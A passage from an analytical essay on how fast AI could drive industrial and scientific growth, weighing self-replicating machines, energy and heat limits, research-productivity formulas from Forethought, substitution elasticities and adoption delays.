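Smaller machines can copy themselves faster because their parts move shorter distances. A robot hand moving at one metre a second crosses a metre in a second and a micrometre in a millionth of a second. A reader of *Part 3* applied this to ordinary machine shops and estimated that an economy of machines a fifth of the usual size could double in about five weeks. The reader noted that some equipment, including ovens and electric motors, does not follow this rule.

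In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler took the idea much further by imagining an assembler, a microscopic machine that builds things by putting molecules in place. If it contained a billion atoms and could place a million a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. In ten hours, 36 doublings would turn one assembler into 68 billion. Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes slower production systems, which could double their own capital in under 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours.

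Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that such a machine could not control enough atoms at once to carry out reactions, because its fingers would be too thick and would stick to the atoms. Drexler replied that assemblers would not need such fingers, and that ribosomes already build complicated molecules by bringing the right parts together. Ribosomes show that molecular construction is possible, but they work in water with a limited set of ingredients, so they do not show that a machine could build almost anything.

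If Drexler is right, molecular machines would be the rapid infrastructure in Yudkowsky's scenario. They would cut industry's doubling time from weeks to hours, which is far closer to the five-minute limit than anything else in this debate. A thousandfold increase would still take about 28 hours at 10,000 seconds per doubling, or 2.8 hours at 1,000 seconds.

### Energy, heat and complicated parts

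An assembler copies itself quickly only while it has enough materials and energy. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) reports that many single-celled organisms need about 10,000 joules to make a gram of new cells, close to the 13,000 joules that Binder allows for a gram of ordinary steel. A kilogram of cells that doubled every 20 minutes would therefore need at least 8 kilowatts, as much as the average sunlight falling on 40 square metres of a sunny site.

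Molecular machines with similar needs could multiply very quickly at first by using existing power stations. One gigawatt would be enough to make 100 kilograms of them a second, or more than 8,000 tonnes a day. To keep multiplying, they would then have to expand their own power supply. Binder argues that nanotechnology would still need weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and move it over long distances. If it did everything locally, Binder cannot rule out a doubling time of several days.

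Doubling in minutes on sunlight looks much harder. The two light-absorbing layers in Binder's panel would take about two hours to generate the energy needed to make them with today's processes, even without counting plastic, wires or batteries. A better process might greatly shorten that time, but the machines would also have to collect their raw materials and put each new panel in place.

Heat is a further problem for large machines. If a kilogram of machinery used 10 million joules to copy itself in five minutes, and a tenth of that became heat, it would give off 3.3 kilowatts, slightly more than a household kettle. Tiny machines lose heat easily because they have a lot of surface for their size, but a tonne of them packed together would need powerful cooling. Thermodynamics does not appear to set the speed limit for living cells, since work by the physicist Jeremy England suggests that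 bacteria could grow much faster without breaking the second law (Trafton, 2013, *How quickly can a bacterium grow?*).

Power stations that release new heat would cause harmful warming well before their output matched the sunlight reaching Earth. Fusion plants producing 10,000 terawatts would add about 20 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface, roughly five times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway.

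Complicated parts can be a tighter limit than energy or heat. The engineer Adrian Bowyer's 3D printer, RepRap, can print many of its own plastic parts but not its motors or chips. If a factory could make 99 per cent of its own parts and outsiders supplied the rest at a fixed rate, the number of factories would grow linearly rather than exponentially. To grow exponentially, an industry that builds itself therefore has to include the machines to make every part, or have suppliers that grow as fast as it does.

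### Whether bacteria refute the limit

Bacteria show that a physical system can build a copy of itself in minutes. *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes and *Vibrio natriegens* in less than ten. In that time a cell takes in raw materials, builds thousands of kinds of molecules and makes another complete cell. Nahas lists the size of a cell's genome among the limits on how fast it can divide. *E. coli* takes about 40 minutes to copy its DNA, but a fast-growing cell partly gets around this limit by starting the next copy before it has finished the last.

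But a bacterium copies a fixed design. It does not make the glass flask it lives in, the sugar it eats or the computer an AI runs on. Binder makes a similar point about the fastest algae, which double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity or form large, stable structures. Growing a billion more bacteria also produces no new inventions, apart from any that arise through mutation.

A reader's comment on *The Industrial Explosion* suggests a way around this. Engineers could breed huge numbers of small organisms, merge them into larger living robots, much as a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, and have those robots build ordinary factories. But insects are slow to reshape the living material they have grown. A fruit fly spends about four of its seven days of development as a pupa. Building the factories would then take more time.

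Even simple copying takes hours to produce anything large. One bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so growing a tonne from it takes 60 doublings, or 20 hours at 20 minutes each. Starting with a kilogram would cut that to ten doublings, or 3.3 hours. Bacteria show that physics allows very fast copying, which weakens any claim that industry must always take months to double, but not that an AI could design, build and test a century's worth of new machines in five minutes.

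### A slower path

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026) describes how the growth might take much longer to begin. RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI. The post argues that future AI may think 100 to 1,000 times faster than people but learn new skills slowly, because each major advance requires training another model. Training would become much faster only with much more computing power, and the post forecasts that growth in computing power will slow around 2032 as chipmaking machines run short.

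| Step | Years |
|---|---|
| AI begins to improve itself | 2028–2032 |
| AI makes robots useful for most work | 2030–2034 |
| Automated industry matches human industry in how much computing power it can build | 2034–2039 |
| Ten doublings, one a year, increase that capacity a thousandfold | 2044–2050 |

The author presents this timetable as an upper bound and gives a 50 per cent chance of takeoff by 2032. The author argues that even slow learners would be a thousand times faster with a thousand times the computing power, so they would soon make any breakthroughs they still needed. One commenter objects that investors would not wait for AI to make robots profitable. They spent heavily on AI data centres because they expected future profits, and might do the same for robots, which would bring the later dates forward.

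The estimate for the last step is probably too slow if manufacturers learn from experience. If the doubling time started at one year and halved after every three doublings, ten doublings would take 5.4 years instead of ten. The earlier steps depend more on how fast existing companies can change what they make. Binder's estimate of four years for the first doubling of electricity suggests that several years is reasonable for those steps.

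People might also choose slower growth. According to the introductory note to *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), an interview with Binder, Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. Binder expects regulation to slow the growth but thinks stopping it would be very hard, because any country that allowed it would soon be much richer than the others.

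### Starting in the 2070s

If the AI in the message-board poster's scenario arrived in the 2070s, it would begin with more machines than if it arrived today. More than four million industrial robots now work in factories. If their number kept doubling every six years, there would be about a billion by the early 2070s. If the AI needed ten billion, reaching that number would take about 11 doublings from today, but between three and four from the 2070s.

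The head start matters most if robots multiply slowly, because the eight doublings already done would save eight years if each took a year but only eight weeks if each took a week. It may also matter less for power than for robots. Growing at 3 per cent a year, electricity generation would double only twice by the 2070s, so an industry that used 100 times today's electricity would still need between four and five more doublings.

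These projections assume that no earlier AI has set off an industrial explosion. If one had, the 2070s might begin with as many robots and laboratories as a more intelligent AI could use, and that AI could start a million experiments on its first day. But if it invented a machine that needed a new kind of factory, building the factory would still take time, because only so many robots can fit on a building site and the concrete would take as long to harden as it does now.

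## How much of a century fits into a decade

More laboratories and robots could speed up research even if no single experiment got shorter. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, even with physical work slowing it down. They illustrate the pace by replaying history from 1925 at ten times its speed. In that replay, astronauts land on the Moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test comes around 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

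Their ten years would begin soon after AI systems together contribute as much to research as all human researchers do. They accept that the extra research might take a few years to turn into technology, but think this would delay the century of progress without preventing it.

### A formula for technological progress

Forethought uses a standard formula from economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 / A^2.4

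S is research effort, A is the level of technology, measured by productivity, and α is a constant. The exponents allow for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find, as λ and β did in Ord's equation. With these values, 100 times the effort makes progress only about 32 times as fast, and each doubling of A cuts the growth rate from the same effort to about a fifth. The exponent 2.4 comes from economic data for 1930 to 2015, while 0.75 is a common assumption.

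Research effort has grown by about 4 per cent a year, which in this formula sustains productivity growth of 1.25 per cent a year. At that rate, a century of progress multiplies productivity by about 3.5.

Forethought estimates that research effort would have to rise by a factor of 600 or more to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Effort growing at 4 per cent a year becomes about 50 times as large over a century. To follow the same path ten times as fast, researchers need 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times the usual effort at every point. Multiplying 50 by 21.5 gives about 1,100 times today's effort by the end of the decade. Forethought's figure is lower because Forethought compounds the growth only once a year.

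In Forethought's conservative scenario, AI becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year and the number of chips available to run it doubles. The research effort AI can supply therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which would bring roughly 300 years of progress.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

Research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to run them. Forethought allows for these physical inputs, P, by combining them with cognitive work, C:

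S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.3 reflects the roughly 30 per cent of research spending that does not go on labour. If P stays fixed, making progress ten times as fast takes 80 times the cognitive work at the start, which is 3.7 times the 21.5 in the simpler version. By the end of the decade it takes about 22,000 times as much as at the beginning. That is still a small fraction of ten million, which would bring about 170 years of progress.

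Physical limits look this mild because the formula multiplies the two inputs. Doubling the cognitive work always raises research effort by 62 per cent, however scarce laboratories become, so the formula lets thinking replace experiments without limit. It also sets no minimum time for progress. In the version without physical inputs, about 100 billion times today's effort would bring a century of progress in five minutes. In Forethought's faster scenario, effort grows 100-trillion-fold in a decade. The formula therefore cannot be right at such extremes, and its estimates for periods of years are only as reliable as its assumption about replacing experiments.

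In a footnote, Forethought considers a much less favourable formula, which it credits to the economist Philip Trammell. AI researchers would first take on the work that many of them can do at once. As their number grew, less of this work would remain, until progress depended on experiments that have to run one after another. To represent this, the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of research effort:

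growth rate of technology = θ × ln(S)

θ is a constant, and Forethought chooses the units of S so that a small increase in effort has the same effect at first as in the main formula. Ten million times the effort then raises growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year, a speedup of about 13, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

But effort reaches ten million times its starting level only at the end of the decade. If it grows fivefold every year, the average speedup is about seven, so the decade brings about 70 years of progress, and less once ideas get harder to find. Forethought concedes that its case is no longer clear under this formula. Five minutes would be too short, because effort would have to increase by a factor with about six million digits.

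### When laboratories limit the thinkers

Another way to drop the assumption of unlimited replacement is to combine the two inputs as a weighted harmonic mean:

S = 1 / (0.7/C + 0.3/P)

With P fixed at 1, this is Amdahl's law with a waiting share of 30 per cent. Ten times the cognitive work raises research effort 2.7 times, and unlimited cognitive work raises it only 3.3 times. Some of that effort is duplicated, so progress is at most 2.5 times as fast. That speed would also fall as ideas got harder to find, so ten years would yield roughly 18 years of progress.

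To make progress ten times as fast at the start, researchers would also need about 6.5 times the physical inputs. The world could afford that. Research and development takes up 2 to 3 per cent of world output, and if physical inputs make up 30 per cent of that, multiplying them by 6.5 would use about 5 per cent of world output. But staying ten times as fast for the whole decade would require about 330 times today's physical inputs by the end, which is more than the world economy now produces.

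The outcome therefore depends on how quickly physical inputs can grow. Forethought expects companies to move people into running experiments first and to use robots later. With unlimited thinking from the start, the harmonic mean gives these times for a century of progress:

| Growth of physical inputs to research | Time for a century of progress |
|---|---|
| 4% a year | 72 years |
| doubling every two years | 16 years |
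| doubling every year | 9.4 years |
| doubling every six months | 5.4 years |
| doubling every month | 14 months |

A century of progress could fit into ten years if laboratories and their equipment doubled every year, even if thinking is a poor substitute for experiments. That growth rate is close to the early estimates for an economy run by robots. The calculation includes how many experiments researchers can run but not how long each one takes, so it would be too optimistic if the experiments had to be done one after another and together took longer than the times in the table.

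### Evidence on whether thinking can replace equipment

The two ways of combining inputs differ in their elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in Forethought's formula and 0.5 in the harmonic mean. Any elasticity below 1 caps what extra thinking can achieve, but the height of the cap varies enormously. With physical inputs fixed at a 30 per cent weight, unlimited thinking would achieve the following:

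| Elasticity | Greatest speedup at the start | Progress in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 2.5 times | 18 years |
| 0.7 | 8 times | 41 years |
| 0.8 | 37 times | 83 years |

Thinking alone can make progress ten times as fast, even briefly, only if the elasticity is above about 0.72. The most direct estimate is 0.7 to 0.8, a range that includes 0.72. It comes from *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023), which estimated how American research between 1968 and 2019 depended on researchers and equipment, using patent applications to measure output.

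Over those years, the stock of research equipment grew by 3.4 per cent a year and patent applications by 3.2 per cent, while the number of researchers grew by only 2.1 per cent. Growiec and colleagues conclude that finding ideas now requires more sophisticated equipment, but that the ideas themselves have not become harder to find. If so, part of what Forethought's formula counts as a shortage of ideas is a shortage of equipment, and extra laboratories would help more than the formula implies.

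The estimate is a weak guide to what AI could do. Patent applications do not measure how important an invention is, although the results were similar with other measures of research output. A larger problem is that the estimate comes from a period when equipment grew about fivefold and the number of researchers about threefold, and nobody knows whether the same elasticity would hold if cognitive work grew a million times more than equipment.

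In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use a much lower elasticity, 0.3, for the tasks that make up the economy. They base this on studies of how easily businesses replace workers with machines. Most of these studies put the elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti treat those figures as upper limits because businesses can also change which tasks they automate.

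The history of computing also suggests that computing cannot easily replace everything else. Chips now have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3 to 3 per cent. If computing were an easy substitute, businesses would probably have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper. This evidence is about the whole economy, though, not laboratories. Jones and Tonetti's elasticity also holds the method of doing each task fixed, whereas a program such as AlphaFold changes the method.

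### Choosing better experiments

Forethought also argues that if experiments became the bottleneck, AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most useful ones and analysing the results. Jaffe and Sherburn (*TasteVal*, 2026) measured the savings from better choices in AI research. They gave AI models and 24 human experts open-ended problems, such as choosing the data for training a model. Each participant proposed experiments, had the same AI coding agent carry them out, and interpreted the results. The experiments ran one at a time on a single chip, for up to 40 hours of chip time.

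Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt at each problem (plausible range 1.15 to 4.4), meaning it needed less than half the chip time to reach the same result. Because the chip ran experiments one after another, using less chip time also meant less waiting. Jaffe and Sherburn note that extra chips would not have the same effect, because they allow more experiments in each round but not more rounds of learning.

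The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued, they would be ten times as efficient as the experts within about seven months. But the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. AI is quickly getting better at reaching a good result with fewer experiments, but is improving more slowly at surpassing that result. The problems also had quick feedback and easily checked results, which experiments on people rarely have.

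Some readers of Amodei's essay doubt that any bottleneck would keep limiting progress given so much intelligence. One argued that even if experiments had to be done in sequence, with no shortcuts, AI would fairly soon develop nanotechnology, if it is physically possible, and use it to run them much faster. The same reader thought that robots with human abilities would be enough to make experiments at least ten times faster than working through people.

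This is a good reason not to treat today's elasticity as permanent, and laboratories could plausibly work ten times faster where staffing causes most of the delay. But under the reader's argument, AI would still have to build something first, and building it would use up some of the same ten years.

### Weak links in the economy

Forethought's first answer to the problem of slow experiments is that progress is an average across fields, so gains in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for a standstill in medicine and particle physics. This argument is stronger for a few years of progress than for a century. As a product becomes cheap, people often spend a smaller share of their money on it, so further improvements to it add less to the average. Farming, for example, employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and now accounts for less than 1 per cent of the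 country's output.

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In one of their calculations, AI becomes infinitely productive at cognitive tasks that make up a third of the economy. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, total output rises by only 18 per cent, because the other two-thirds of tasks are no faster than before.

They also simulate gradual automation, including the automation of research. If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and becomes infinite around 2060 in the version where machines eventually do everything. The infinity comes from the mathematics, as in Solomonoff's series, but the main result is the decades of slow acceleration before it.

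*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example of a weak link in research. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test. Such decisions are cognitive work, so a far more intelligent AI could take them over. Human labour is also the scarce input in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. Their results therefore give strong reason to doubt a sudden jump while people still do some essential tasks, but they provide little evidence about an economy in which AI and robots do every task and only the experiments take time.

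Most of the disagreement with AI optimists concerns when that economy will arrive. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between the two groups largely to how seriously they take weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come much earlier than Jones does, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest case.

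In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil (2025), then a researcher at Epoch AI, put the median time until AI could do all remote work at about 20 years. He gave only a 10 per cent chance that, at some point in the following decade, AI software would progress ten times faster for several months without a large increase in computing power. In his view, AI research needs more chips and real-world data as well as more thinking, and a few data centres full of simulated researchers cannot supply those chips and data.

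Erdil still considers explosive growth plausible once AI has automated much of the economy, because all these inputs can then grow together. He disagrees with Forethought mainly about what has to happen first, and less about whether progress could become very fast. His doubts about AI research have held up reasonably well so far. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic is far short of tenfold, and the company's computing power was growing at the same time.

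### Waits that people choose

Inventing something is also different from getting people to use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan separates invention, product development and spread through society, and expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. A later article on the same project, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, says that companies have to build products, reorganise their work and comply with regulations before a new AI capability has economic effects.

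Narayanan notes that American factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the productivity gain came in the 1920s. The old factories drove all their machines from one central shaft, and owners had to redesign the buildings and the work before separate motors helped much.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives even longer times in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, that software takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that a technology must be used on a large scale for over 50 years to reshape the economy. Brooks first saw a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987. Nearly four decades later, Waymo, the leading American self-driving car company, has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the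 city's cars.

When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always make the mistake of thinking their own time is different. The warning is fair, but people did the research and engineering in all his examples, so the examples do not show how long the same steps would take for machines that think much faster. He also chose slow cases. By contrast, people around the world had received ten billion doses of COVID-19 vaccines about 14 months after the first mRNA vaccine against the disease was authorised.

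People could shorten these delays, unlike the time it takes for a cell to grow, concrete to harden or the immune system to respond to a vaccine. In 2020, for example, the FDA's expert advisers met to discuss the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results. The agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance, and lawmakers could cut that to one day.

Shortening a wait can do harm, however. At ten times the speed of real history, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that he and the others involved would probably have taken a different and much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within a day. Forethought compares rapid technological progress to an ordinary century in which people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

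People might therefore decide to slow progress down. Amodei, who expects a century of progress in biology to take five to ten years, says this is probably close to the fastest pace society can absorb without extreme turbulence. His forecast is partly about what people will accept, so it is not an estimate of how fast experiments could go.

Slow adoption could also hold back invention, since researchers use new instruments and materials only after someone has made them widely available. Narayanan and Kapoor question the prediction of a century of progress in a decade for another reason. In *Could AI slow science?*, they argue that science produces far more papers than it used to without proportionally more progress, and that AI could make this worse. Their argument is a reason to be careful with any formula that treats more research effort as more progress, though a far more capable AI might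 also be better at identifying important results.

### Estimating one technology at a time

All the formulas above describe progress in general, and an average cannot show when any particular invention would arrive. It can even point the wrong way, since measured economic growth could in principle fall while machines were automating everything. In July 2026 Epoch AI therefore proposed estimating the times separately, in three steps:

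1. Choose a technology and define it precisely, for example a spacecraft that reaches another star, builds copies of itself from local materials and sends them on at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State what AI can do. The assumptions might cover how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long those workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

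Engineers have made useful predictions of this kind before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites above the equator could relay radio and television around the world, about 19 years before it happened. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes, and that a full list of such predictions might look much worse. Both men showed that something could work, but neither calculated how long it would take to build, which is the harder part of the proposal.

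To address the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligent AI would do, Epoch AI suggests starting with a billion AI workers that are each only as good as the best human experts. If those workers could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion more intelligent workers could too.

Even if human-level workers would need thirty years, more intelligent ones might find a quicker route. To show that no AI could do it sooner, someone would have to identify steps that every route includes and find the minimum time for each. For a treatment that has to protect people for twenty years, one such step is observing the protection, which takes at least twenty years. Nobody has yet identified those steps for a better battery or a new kind of computer chip.
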